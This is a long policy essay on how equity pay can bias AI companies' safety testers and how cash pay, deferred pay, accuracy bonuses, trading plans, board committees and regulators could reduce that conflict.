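There is no public evidence that owning equity has biased safety testers' results. No tester has admitted to softening a result to protect their shares, no leaked document shows one doing so, and no researcher has compared testers who own equity with testers who don't. Even the critics who have left AI companies mostly blame competition for safety problems.

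The scrapping of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that equity does not strongly bias safety testers. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI routinely offers its technical staff equity, so some of the people who tested the model probably had shares to lose. They still produced results bad enough that OpenAI cancelled a release only weeks away. But the model's faults may have been too obvious to explain away. Equity is more likely to affect a close call, and a company has no reason to announce that it nearly held a model back.

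One of Anthropic's risk reports looks more like what a biased tester would produce. In February 2026 the company concluded in the report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR, which had access to some non-public material, did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). The conclusion may still be correct, and METR's finding does not show that equity influenced the report. The weak support could also have come from haste, the difficulty of the question or an honest disagreement about standards. To investigate whether equity played a part, an outsider would at least need to know who drafted the report and how much equity each of them held.

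## How could AI safety testers' pay be restructured?

An AI company could remove most of the conflict of interest in its testers' future pay by replacing their equity with cash. If it is short of cash, it could get nearly the same result by promising each tester shares worth a fixed dollar amount and selling them on the day they vest. Neither change addresses the shares that testers already own, or the executives who hold far more shares and can overrule the testers.

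The big AI companies don't appear to have published a scheme of this kind, so the comparison below rests on invented figures.

### One tester, six pay packages

A hypothetical tester earns a salary of $400,000 a year. When the tester joined, the company also promised shares worth $4 million, which vest evenly over four years, or $1 million a year. Two years later, the tester has received half of the shares and sold none, and the share price is the same as when the tester joined.

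Three things might then happen. The tester's finding could delay a model and lower the share price by 5%, like the lasting setback in the earlier example. The company could collapse, which would make its shares worthless and stop it from paying anyone. Or every leading AI company could pause training more powerful models, and their shares could fall by 40%.

The table shows how much the tester would lose of the $4 million expected from the equity or its replacement over the four years. It leaves out tax and the $400,000 salary, which is the same in every package.

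| Package | Delayed model | Company collapse | Industry-wide pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present package, all shares kept | $200,000 | $4,000,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Cash instead of equity | $0 | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| Automatic sale at vesting | $100,000 | $2,000,000 | $800,000 |
| Diversified fund | $2,000 | $2,020,000 | $320,000 |
| Cash, half of it deferred, with malus | $0 | $3,000,000 | $0 |
| Equity that pays only if AI proves safe and beneficial | $200,000 | $4,000,000 | $2,080,000 |

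#### Cash instead of equity

Under Adam Scholl's proposal, the tester earns $1.4 million a year and loses no money if a model is delayed. The company should pay the extra million as salary, because a manager could cut a discretionary bonus after an unwelcome finding.

A tester on this package still wants the company to survive. If it collapses, they lose two more years of pay, at $1 million a year on top of their old salary, at least until they find another job. This partly answers the worry that staff without shares would not care what happened to their employer. It is less certain that the tester would lose nothing in an industry-wide pause, because a company that has stopped training new models may cut staff, and a tester on $1.4 million is expensive to keep.

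Tax is no obstacle to paying testers in cash instead of stock units. In the United States, an employee owes income tax on a stock unit's full value when it vests, as if it were wages, so a tester who gets cash instead owes about the same. The tester gives up the chance to gain if the shares rise later, and the lower tax rate on that gain if they keep the shares for more than a year.

#### Automatic sale at vesting

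Under automatic sale, the company still awards shares, but a broker sells them the day they vest. The tester then holds no vested shares, but the $2 million in unvested shares still moves with the share price. Automatic sale therefore only halves the money the tester loses by delaying a model.

A company can remove most of the other half by promising $250,000 of shares each quarter, instead of a fixed number of shares, and working out the number on the vesting day. If the price has fallen by 5%, the tester gets about 5% more shares, which still sell for $250,000. The figures are then the same as for cash. The buyers of the shares provide the money, so the company keeps its own cash, and existing shareholders bear the cost because they own a slightly smaller part of the company. This version is an illustration, but European bank guidance already makes a similar distinction, since the EBA objects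 to promises of a fixed number of shares in what is supposed to be fixed pay.

Selling at vesting adds little tax for stock units, because the tester has just been taxed on nearly the same value. Options are more complicated, because ordinary options are taxed on exercise, and incentive stock options lose their favourable tax treatment if the tester sells the shares within a year of exercising the options.

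Shares in an unlisted company don't trade daily. The company could buy testers' shares itself at a recent price or find outside investors to buy them, but such sales are occasional and often exclude newcomers. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* described one before Anthropic's listing, in which outside investors were to buy shares from current and former staff with at least a year's service, so newer testers could not have sold.

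#### A diversified fund

The company could instead promise testers units in a fund that owns shares in thousands of companies. This appeals to people who want their savings to grow. American ethics rules offer a precedent by generally letting federal officials own diversified mutual funds, even when a fund holds shares in companies their work affects.

The figures in the table assume that the tester's employer makes up 1% of the fund, and that a fifth of the fund is in companies whose shares would fall by 40% in an industry-wide AI pause. A delay to one model would barely affect the fund, but a pause would reduce its value by 8%, or $320,000 of the tester's $4 million. The employer could choose a fund that excludes AI developers, chipmakers and cloud providers, though it would have to decide how far to extend the exclusion. Testers rarely make a finding that leads to such a pause, but it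 would be the most important finding of their career, so the exclusion seems worth the trouble.

#### Deferred cash with malus

Banks already use this design, although EU rules also make them pay part of large bonuses in shares. In the AI version, the tester gets half of each year's extra million immediately, and the company holds the rest for four years. The company can cancel the held part if the tester concealed results or was careless.

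The company needs to define concealment and carelessness before testing starts. Concealment could mean deleting a record, leaving a successful attempt out of the report, or choosing settings that the tester knew would make the model look weak. Carelessness could mean skipping steps in the test plan without saying so. An honest mistake after careful work should carry no penalty, or testers will protect themselves by declaring every model dangerous.

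An AI company can investigate such cases more easily than a bank, which cannot rerun a refused trade, because the company can keep a copy of an old model and test it again years later. The reviewers would have to use the methods the tester had at the time, because better methods will almost always find something new. They should also examine a random sample of old reports, including those that raised alarms. If they looked only at models that had done harm, a tester who raised false alarms would never face a review.

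The company could also misuse malus to punish testers. An executive who resents a delay could accuse the tester responsible of carelessness, so people outside management should decide whether to cancel deferred pay. Creditors can also take the deferred money if the company fails, which is why this tester loses $1 million more in a collapse than one paid entirely in cash. The company could put the money in a trust that creditors can't reach, but then the tester may owe tax on it years before receiving it.

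American tax law also generally requires the company to fix the dates of deferred payments in advance. If the company breaks the rules, the employee can owe tax immediately, plus an additional 20%. Malus is more practical than clawback in California, where the law generally forbids employers to take back wages they have already paid.

Deferring some pay is probably worth these complications for a senior tester who signs risk reports. It is harder to justify for a junior tester, who may need the money sooner and has less power to conceal anything.

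#### Equity that pays only if AI turns out well

A commenter on Scholl's proposal suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company or anyone else produced AI that was safely and massively improving the world. The commenter meant it for all technical staff, partly because replacing everyone's equity with cash might cost too much.

The suggestion has no detailed terms, so the table uses illustrative ones. The tester receives twice as many shares, worth $8 million, but can't sell any for ten years. An independent panel then decides whether AI has proved safe and beneficial, and if it hasn't, the shares are cancelled. With a 50% chance of a payout, the award is worth about $4 million.

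This is an appealing statement of the company's purpose, but it does little to change a tester's incentives over an individual finding. If a delay lowers the share price by 5%, the tester still loses $200,000 unless the delay also improves the odds of a good outcome. To break even, the tester would have to believe that delaying this one model raises the chance of a payout from 50% to almost 53%, and few delays could improve the whole world's odds by that much.

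The pause is worse for the tester because it lowers the share price by 40% and may also make it less likely that AI has transformed the world by the deadline. If the chance of a payout drops to 40%, the award is worth $8 million × 0.6 × 0.4, or $1.92 million. The tester loses more than under the present package, even though the pause might be necessary for safety. The company could pay a fixed sum instead of shares and count a justified pause as a success, but a panel would still have to agree, a decade later, on whether the pause had been justified.

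### What would 100 testers cost?

Paying each of 100 people $1 million a year in cash instead of equity would take $100 million in cash a year. That is about 13 hours of Anthropic's revenue, which was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The switch would hardly change the company's operating loss for that quarter. Companies already record equity pay as an expense, so the main effect would be on cash rather than reported profit.

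In return, the company would issue about 1.2 million fewer shares a year at the $83 listing price, out of roughly 18 billion.

The actual cost depends on how testers value cash compared with shares. Some would accept $700,000 in cash in place of $1 million in shares that they can't yet sell, which would lower the cost to $70 million. Others expect the shares to rise sharply and might want $1.5 million, which would raise it to $150 million. A company should base the amount on what several employers offer for similar work, valuing awards on the day they are granted, so that testers' pay doesn't follow the company's own share price.

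A young company with ten testers and $50 million in annual revenue would need $10 million, a fifth of that revenue. It might pay part in cash and part in a fund when it can afford to, and until then have an outside organisation repeat its most important tests.

### Bonuses for alarms, clearances and accuracy

A flat salary gives a tester no financial reason to be especially careful, but the obvious bonuses make the testing worse.

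If a tester examines 40 versions of a model in a year and two are dangerous, a bonus of $20,000 for every alarm would pay $40,000 for flagging only those two and $800,000 for flagging all 40. Managers would soon ignore the alarms. A bonus of $20,000 for every version cleared would reward the tester for clearing dangerous versions. It would also reward speed, since a quick test that finds nothing pays as much as a thorough one. Even a bonus for being right fails when danger is rare, because a tester who clears every version without testing it is right 95% of the time.

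Another commenter on Scholl's proposal asked why a company shouldn't withhold all pay from its evaluators until they could prove they were right, and then award them a huge prize. The reply was that this would exclude capable people who have no other income. It could also distort evaluators' judgement, because someone short of money is easier to pressure, and a person who works without proper pay may be getting something from somebody else. Evaluators who were right might also go unpaid, because if the company heeds their warning and holds back a model, the proof may never come.

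A better bonus would reward something that the company can check within weeks. In Gujarat, auditors earned more when a second team got similar readings. An AI company could ask each tester to predict whether a second team, with more time, will get the model to perform a dangerous task. It could then pay:

bonus = $40,000 × (1 − (r − x)²)

Here r is the probability the tester reported, and x is 1 if the second team succeeds and 0 if it fails. Meteorologists have long judged weather forecasts with a score of this kind, because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A tester who believes the second team has a 30% chance of success expects $31,600 from reporting 30% and $28,000 from reporting 0%.

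A weakness of this example bonus is that both teams may miss the same thing. A company could check for that by planting models with a known dangerous skill among the ones the teams test. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. With or without this check, the bonus should be small compared with the salary, since a large one would tempt the two teams to share their findings with each other.

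### Deciding who is covered

Under EU rules, banks identify their material risk takers mainly by role, and add some highly paid staff, starting at €500,000.

An AI company can borrow the banking rules' list of roles but not their €500,000 pay threshold, which would cover a large part of its technical staff. Banks can focus on senior people because a junior compliance analyst rarely decides anything. An AI company should include junior testers too, because a junior tester may be the only person who knows how hard anyone tried to get a dangerous answer out of a model.

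As an illustration, the rules could cover anyone who, in the past year, did one of these things:

- chose, built or ran a test that the company relied on in a risk report
- interpreted the results, or wrote or edited the report
- could approve the report, delay it or send it back
- appraised any of these people or set their pay

The first group includes engineers who maintain the testing software, whose work matters more as testing becomes automated. It excludes a researcher who answers one technical question for the testing team. The second and third groups include some managers who wouldn't call themselves testers. In a company of several thousand people, the list might have 100 to 200 names.

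The company should draw up the list before each round of testing and record every later change. Otherwise it could take someone off the list after an awkward result, or describe a well-connected engineer as just an adviser.

The rules should also cover a spouse's shares, as the rules for company auditors do, because households usually share their money. They should include shares in direct competitors, like those Jacob Coxon held in OpenAI, because a tester's finding can move the price of those shares too.

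### Existing shares and staff who change jobs

Rules that apply only to new awards would barely affect Anthropic's long-serving testers, because they already hold most of their stake in the company. The same problem arises whenever an engineer moves into testing.

Unvested awards are easier to handle. *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (Rao, 2026), a filing by Anthropic's chief financial officer, gives the vesting terms of one executive's options. A quarter vests after about a year, then one forty-eighth of the total vests each month, provided he stays. An engineer with a $4 million award on those terms who moves into testing after 18 months has received $1.5 million of it. The company could convert the other $2.5 million into cash and pay it on the original dates, at about $83,000 a month for 30 months. The engineer loses nothing on the day of the move, and the company doesn't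 pay twice. Keeping the original dates also helps avoid the tax penalty on rearranged deferred pay.

The company could set the conversion price as the average share price over three months that it has chosen in advance, so that nobody can pick a favourable day. Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the listing price of $83 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). Converting at that close instead of the listing price would have given the engineer over $400,000 more.

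Vested shares belong to the employee, so a company can't simply take them, but it can make selling them a condition of taking a testing job. It could let existing testers choose between selling their shares over a year or two and moving to other work.

Requiring testers to sell their shares could leave them with a large tax bill. A Californian in the top tax brackets pays up to about 37% in federal and state tax on the gain from shares held for more than a year, so an early employee whose $10 million of shares cost almost nothing would owe up to about $3.7 million. They would owe this tax whenever they sold, but a forced sale makes them pay it sooner and prevents them from leaving the shares to their children, who could generally avoid income tax on the gain. Federal officials who must sell shares to avoid a conflict of interest can postpone the tax by putting the money into government bonds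 or diversified funds, but testers at private companies cannot. Testers could give shares to charity without paying tax on the gain, but as with the pledges discussed earlier, this removes the conflict only once the charity has sold them.

A blind trust, in which someone else manages the tester's shares, wouldn't help at first. The tester knows which shares went in and will assume the trust still holds them until the trustee has had time to sell.

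A newly listed company's contracts with the banks that ran its listing also restrict share sales. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported that first-day sales were capped at 10% of the restricted shares for current and former staff and the non-founder directors and officers as a group. A company that wants its testers to sell sooner would have to negotiate an exception before it lists.

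Until a tester has sold most of their shares, the company can limit what they decide. The engineer in the example could run tests while someone else interprets the results, and should not test any model they helped build. US ethics rules have long allowed federal officials to work on matters involving a listed company if they own no more than $15,000 of its shares. A similar allowance would save testers from having to report trivial holdings.

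A tester who hopes to return to engineering and receive a large share award has a reason to please the engineers now. A waiting period before the return would help, but a long one would make testing a dead end for ambitious people. One compromise is to give returning testers a standard award of a fixed dollar value that no product manager can change, and to convert it into shares at an average price several months after the move. Without the delay, a tester about to move would gain from a low share price, because the fixed sum would buy more shares. In the audit-committee experiment, students who expected shares later preferred overly cautious accounts.

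### Selling shares while knowing secret results

American law bars employees from trading their company's shares while aware of important information the public doesn't have, if the trade breaches a duty to the company, its shareholders or the source of the information. Nixon Peabody's *SEC adopts new requirements for Rule 10b5-1 insider trading plans* (2022) traces the ban to the Securities Exchange Act and the SEC's Rule 10b-5. The ban also covers shares in unlisted companies, but the problem arises far more often when employees can sell their shares every day.

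Information is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably care about it when deciding whether to buy or sell. When an event is uncertain, courts weigh how likely it is against how much it would matter. A routine test that confirms expectations is unlikely to qualify, but a result that may sink the company's next big model could qualify long before anyone has decided what to do about it. If that result has a 50% chance of lowering the share price by 5%, the expected fall is 2.5%, or $37.5 billion at Anthropic's listing value. The law sets no fixed percentage, but few lawyers would advise the tester to sell. The ban also covers good news, so a tester who knows that a doubtful model has passed can't buy shares before the company announces the result.

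Listed companies usually let most employees trade the company's shares in the weeks after each set of quarterly results. Testers may know about an unpublished test result in every one of those periods, so they are often the least able to sell, even though they have the best reason to.

A prearranged selling plan is the usual way round this. SEC Rule 10b5-1 (eCFR, *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*) gives people a defence if they arranged the trades before they had inside information. NASPP, an association for people who run company share plans, explains that the plan must be in writing and fix the amount, price and timing of the sales, or a formula for them, and that the employee can't influence the trades afterwards.

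Directors and senior officers must then wait at least 90 days before the first sale, and other employees must wait 30 days. People generally can't have overlapping plans, and they can use a plan for a single trade only once in 12 months (Guarcini, Hamlin and colleagues, 2022, *SEC Adopts Amendments Regarding Rule 10b5-1 Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures*). The employee must also act in good faith.

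The best time for a tester to sign is the first day in the job, before seeing any results. An engineer who moves into testing should sign before the move.

A plan protects the tester from an accusation of insider trading, but it doesn't remove the conflict. A finding that lowers the share price still reduces what the remaining sales bring in. The plan also gives a tester who controls when findings are reported a reason to delay a bad one until after a scheduled sale. If a report would lower the price by 5% and all $1.5 million of the engineer's shares were due to be sold on Friday, holding the report until Monday would save the engineer $75,000. The delay would breach the duty of good faith, but the breach would be hard to prove. With equal weekly sales over a year, the same delay would save only about $1,400, so small, frequent sales are much safer than large ones. The plan also shouldn't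 set a minimum price, because the tester would be left holding the shares if bad news pushed the price below it.

Anthropic has considered something similar for all its employees. In July 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports* said the company might require them to use such plans after the listing, but that it was not known whether it had decided. 董's *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*, a Chinese account of the same story, said part of the aim was to keep information flowing freely among staff. It also cited a law firm's finding that only 13% of the large companies in the S&P 100 index required or encouraged directors and executives to trade exclusively through these plans.

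The motive was legal caution, but a company-wide plan would also suit testers. They would not stand out from their colleagues, and nobody could infer anything from the timing of a sale. The drawback is that employees can no longer choose when to sell, a problem that testers paid in cash don't have.

### Executives who can overrule testers

Paying testers in cash doesn't make executives listen to them, and no company could afford to replace its leaders' equity with cash too. After selling 830,000 shares in late November 2026, Rao still directly held options on 11.1 million more shares. At about $90 a share, those options were worth almost $1 billion, roughly ten times the yearly cost of paying 100 testers in cash, and the founders' holdings are worth many times more.

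A company can instead limit what executives with large holdings can decide alone. For example, it could require a chief executive who wants to release a model against the testers' advice to give written reasons and get the consent of someone with no financial stake. That person would receive the testers' own report, not a summary by management.

Anthropic already has a suitable body in its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. But Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for a release only in limited circumstances, which it would have to widen. Trustees who meet occasionally might also find it hard to refuse a chief executive who says a competitor is about to release a similar model. They would need their own technical advice and enough time to use it.

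Anthropic's filing to go public also described Class E shares, which it planned to issue to employees other than the founders. These shares carry votes on certain limited matters but no right to profits. Testers could hold them like other employees while taking their pay in cash. Ryan Greenblatt raised, without fully endorsing, the objection to cash pay that colleagues may feel less loyalty to testers who are treated differently. Holding the same voting shares might preserve a little of that loyalty without making testers' savings depend on how well the next release does.

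### Setting testers' pay and protecting their jobs

The head of testing should appraise the testers, and a board committee should approve their pay and set the head's pay. This follows the EU's rule that a bank's remuneration committee must directly oversee the pay of its senior risk and compliance officers. Product managers can report facts, such as a missed deadline, but should have no say in how much the testers are paid.

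The committee members' own pay also needs to be independent of business results. American companies commonly give outside directors shares, and a director with $5 million in shares has a financial stake in the next model too. Under the EBA's guidelines for banks, supervisory directors should receive only fixed pay. That is a better precedent for the committee than the EBA's rules for control staff. At Anthropic, the Trust could serve as the committee or choose its members.

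Testers would still lose money if they were dismissed. Under the present package, the tester in the example would lose the salary and $2 million of unvested shares. A company could promise a year's full pay ($1.4 million in the example) to any covered employee it dismisses without serious misconduct. Dismissing five such testers in a year would cost it $7 million. The promise should also apply to a tester who resigns because executives altered or suppressed a report. An outsider should decide whether they did so.

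An EU bank needs its board's approval to remove its head of risk, and an AI company could give its head of testing the same protection. Ordinary testers need protection too, since they often see a problem first. The committee could review any dismissal, demotion or transfer in the year after an adverse finding, and ask the company to show that it would have taken the same action without the finding.

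Paul Moore's case shows why the wording should be broad. HBOS told him he was redundant and appointed a new group risk director at a level above his old one. A rule limited to dismissal for misconduct would not have covered either action. An AI company could also keep every tester but cut their computing budget so much that they could no longer run the tests that matter. The committee should have to approve such cuts too.

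It should still be possible to dismiss testers. Some will be careless or do poor work, and a team that can't remove them will lose its authority with everyone else. The committee will sometimes have to judge, as KPMG did at HBOS, whether a difficult colleague is good at the job. Repeat tests would give it better evidence than interviews, because they show whether the tester's results were right.

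## Who could require and verify such pay rules at AI companies?

No published law, code or agreement requires AI companies to separate their safety testers' pay from business results. The closest is a line about incentives in the EU's Code of Practice, which gives regulators a reason to ask about testers' equity but doesn't require companies to remove it. A company could adopt a pay rule voluntarily, but outsiders would need records of pay, shareholdings and overruled findings to check whether it followed the rule.

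### One line in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning very large-scale dangers. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how they can do this. Under Measure 8.3, companies that sign the Code promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". One sign of such a culture is that a company sets incentives and gives its risk staff enough independence to "encourage an unbiased assessment of the systemic risks stemming from their models".

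Bank regulators used much the same reasoning in 2009, but this line is weaker than any of the bank rules. It doesn't mention pay. Because it is one of seven examples joined by "and/or", a company could point instead to its whistleblower policy and a reassuring staff survey. Even so, a tester with $10 million in shares has few larger incentives, so a company that relies on this line should be able to explain why the shares don't matter.

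The Code is more definite about who does what. It presumes that a large company has allocated responsibilities properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors systemic risk does not also run research or product development. This separates the jobs but does not restrict pay or shareholdings, so the executive could hold $50 million in shares and still fit the description. Under Measure 8.2, boards must also oversee whether risk staff have enough people, money and computing power. This would give a regulator some grounds to question a company that kept its testers but cut their computing budget.

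Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, and says xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list. The Commission accepts the Code as a way to show compliance with the AI Act, and companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means. The Act is binding, but the article on which the safety chapter is based covers testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security, and does not mention pay.

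The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models that carry systemic risk. The Office could ask in a later request how a company sets its testers' incentives, but it probably could not fine the company just for paying them in shares.

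### State laws and a gap in federal law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and give staff a way to raise concerns anonymously. It has no provision on testers' pay, but it defines the whistleblowers it protects as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A future pay rule could cover the same employees, though that definition may leave out the engineers who maintain testing software.

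New York's RAISE Act also centres on published safety plans and incident reports, and does not regulate testers' pay. When the governor signed it in December 2025, her office said the state would set up an oversight office inside its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. Some of the department's staff will therefore know how to examine bonus schemes, though the Act gives them no reason to examine AI testers' bonuses.

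A company could use SB 53 to bind itself to a pay rule. The law requires a large developer to follow its own published framework and forbids materially false statements about whether it has done so. If Anthropic wrote into its framework that testers hold no shares, California's attorney general could seek a penalty if it broke that promise. The maximum is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The company could also drop the promise, as long as it published the change and its reasons, though doing so publicly might harm it more than the penalty would.

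Federal law offers less to build on. Representative Lori Trahan, quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, complained that no federal law governs how companies build or test the most powerful systems and that no independent auditors verify the companies' safety claims. She wants mandatory outside audits and regulators who can enforce and update the requirements. If regulators could update the requirements, they could later add a pay rule without a new law.

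The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal that Congress write SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and then override state laws. A federal law copied from SB 53 and RAISE would have no pay rule and, depending on its wording, might stop states from adding one.

Section 956, Congress's attempt to regulate incentive pay at banks, requires six agencies to agree and has never produced a rule. A law on AI safety testers' pay would have a better chance of taking effect if it named one agency and set out the basic requirement itself.

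### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

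The companies promised four layers of checks, which look a good deal like a bank's three lines of defence with an outside auditor added:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all the others

Judging by webindia123's detailed account, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), none of these layers covers pay. The signatories accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

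In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on deadlines of 31 December 2026 for forming the internal team and hiring the auditor, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for internal controls in place. They will also "aim to" hold the board committee's first compliance review by the January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

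The companies could include pay in the January standards, but they probably won't. The commitments describe technical controls, such as monitoring whether a model enters systems it shouldn't. A company would have to decide for itself to treat the incentives of the people doing the monitoring as a control too.

In banking, the Financial Stability Forum saw that no firm wanted to reform its pay alone. The six AI companies could try to avoid this problem by setting pay rules together at the regular meetings they have agreed to hold on safety standards, but competing employers who agree on pay can break American antitrust law. In 2010 the Justice Department acted against six technology companies, including Google, over agreements not to recruit one another's staff. A government rule that applies to all the AI companies avoids this risk.

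The US government may have unpublished requirements. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the White House reviewed a framework for evaluating AI models with several companies in August but refused to publish it. The framework probably doesn't cover salaries, but outsiders can't check.

### Board committees and internal auditors

An AI company's board could adopt a pay rule without waiting for a government to require one, and could have a committee apply it.

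The usual pay committee is not an ideal fit. Stock-exchange rules generally require it to decide executives' pay, so a board would have to extend its role to testers' pay. Anthropic also need not have a pay committee of independent directors, because its founders hold just over half the votes on general matters, which makes it a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules.

The board committee in the White House accord may be a better place. All six companies have promised one, and it is supposed to hear directly from the internal team and the auditors, so it should know when a tester has delivered bad news. The difficulty is that stock exchanges define an "independent" director mainly as one without close ties to management, and owning shares does not disqualify anyone. Directors with millions of dollars in company shares could therefore count as independent while deciding whether testers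 may own any.

Internal auditors could check whether managers follow the committee's rule. Schuett (2023) argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI companies need an internal audit team, separate from the staff who manage risk, to tell the board whether risk management works. He also warned that senior managers can capture internal auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practices.

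Capture is the more serious concern here, because internal auditors at an AI company would probably receive equity like their colleagues. If an auditor with $5 million in shares found that testers' shares breached the rule, the same reasoning would count against the auditor's own shares. The rule therefore has to cover auditors too.

Hiring outsiders for the audit would avoid some of this. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines how companies can balance independence against the need to protect secret information. That balance is hard to strike in most AI safety audits because an outsider may need to see how a model works. A pay audit needs payroll records and share registers, which accounting firms routinely handle, and doesn't require access to the model.

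### Why trustees and not testers?

Anthropic wants the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust and the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to have no financial stake in the company. The special shares the trustees use to elect most of the board carry no right to profits. But Anthropic has no rule against financial stakes for the testers whose results the trustees and reviewers rely on.

Neither Anthropic nor any other large AI company appears to have explained this difference publicly, but there are plausible reasons for it. The trustees exist to balance shareholders' profits against the public interest, and a trustee with a fortune in shares would clearly undermine that purpose. There are also few trustees, and Anthropic doesn't have to outbid OpenAI for them. Testers are employees in a very competitive labour market, and they advise rather than decide.

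It was easier to start with trustees because of the difference in numbers, but that is a weak reason to stop there, since paying testers in cash would cost Anthropic little. The difference in roles is also a weak reason, because trustees have to rely on what the company tells them about its models, and testers supply much of that information. If shares can distort a trustee's judgement, they can distort a tester's too, and an independent trustee may not notice that a reassuring report came from someone with $10 million at stake.

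The Trust doesn't set employees' pay, but it can elect and remove most of the directors who could set it. It can also ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and could ask the reviewers to record how much equity the report's writers held. That would take one extra page and wouldn't require anyone to sell shares.

### What a verifier would need to see

A company can easily promise to pay its testers in cash. An internal auditor, an accounting firm or a regulator could check that promise fairly easily, because most of the evidence is already in company records.

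| What to check | Where to look | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Covered roles | The dated list of testers, compared with test logs and the names on draft risk reports | People who shape results but are missing from the list |
| Pay mix | Payroll and share-award records for everyone on the list | Bonuses tied to a release, or "cash" that rises with the share price |
| Holdings | Brokerage statements or signed declarations, including spouses | Old shares, shares bought on the market, stakes in competitors |
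| Approvals | Who proposed and approved each raise, bonus, transfer and dismissal | Product managers with a say in testers' pay |
| Overruled findings | Each draft of a report, the final version and the written reasons for changes | Softened conclusions, and releases against the testers' advice |

The verifier should check the pay and holdings of every covered employee instead of taking a sample. If 15 of 150 covered employees still held shares, a random sample of 30 would almost certainly include at least one of them. But if only one person broke the rule, the sample would miss that person 80% of the time, and that person might be the main author of the risk report. A list of 150 people is short enough to check in full.

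Shareholdings are the hardest part to verify, because a company's records show the shares it awarded but not those an employee bought through a broker. Employees could make false declarations about their holdings, but the threat of dismissal should deter most of them. Accounting firms already ask their auditors for similar information.

The record of overruled findings matters because pay rules are of little use if managers ignore the results. The record will be incomplete if managers settle disagreements in conversation before anyone writes them down. Test logs that the software saves automatically are harder to avoid. A verifier could compare them with the report and ask, for example, why a model that succeeded three times at a dangerous task was reported to have "no significant capability".

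The verifier could also check how the company treated testers after they reported dangers. If ten testers reported serious dangers last year and their average raise was 2%, compared with 6% for the other 90, the company should have to explain the gap. Ten people are too few to prove a reprisal, and some may have done poor work, but the verifier could then read those ten testers' files.

Most of this has to stay confidential, since few employees want strangers to know what they own. The company could still publish a short summary of how many people the rule covers, how much of their pay is fixed cash, how many exceptions it made, and how often executives overruled an adverse finding. An outside firm could confirm the figures. If the company is publicly traded, a false summary might also mislead investors, in which case securities law would apply.

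### A bank supervisor's powers, and the AI Office's

A bank supervisor can get nearly everything in the table by asking for it. In the EU, supervisors can demand records, question employees and inspect a bank's offices. They can also limit total bonuses if the bank needs the money to keep its capital sound. American examiners work at the largest banks year-round. American regulators raised only a small number of pay concerns from 2017 to 2022, which suggests that these powers don't guarantee much attention to control staff, but a bank that lies about its bonus scheme still runs a real risk of being caught.

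The AI Office has some comparable powers. It can request documents and information, evaluate a model and demand access to it, order corrective measures, and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 is about $1 billion, roughly a thousand times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

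The powers on Gao's list concern models and paperwork, and do not include inspecting a company's offices or questioning its testers. The larger difference from bank supervision is that the AI Office has no pay rule to enforce, only an example of a healthy culture.

The Office also has few people. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement was about to begin. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code wrote in *AI Act Documents* that the Office's staff are exceptional but few, and constantly face urgent deadlines. Its staff are unlikely to put checking pay ahead of investigating a model that has broken into someone's computer system. But checking pay takes accountants, who are much easier to hire than people who can test an advanced model, so the Office could contract that work out.

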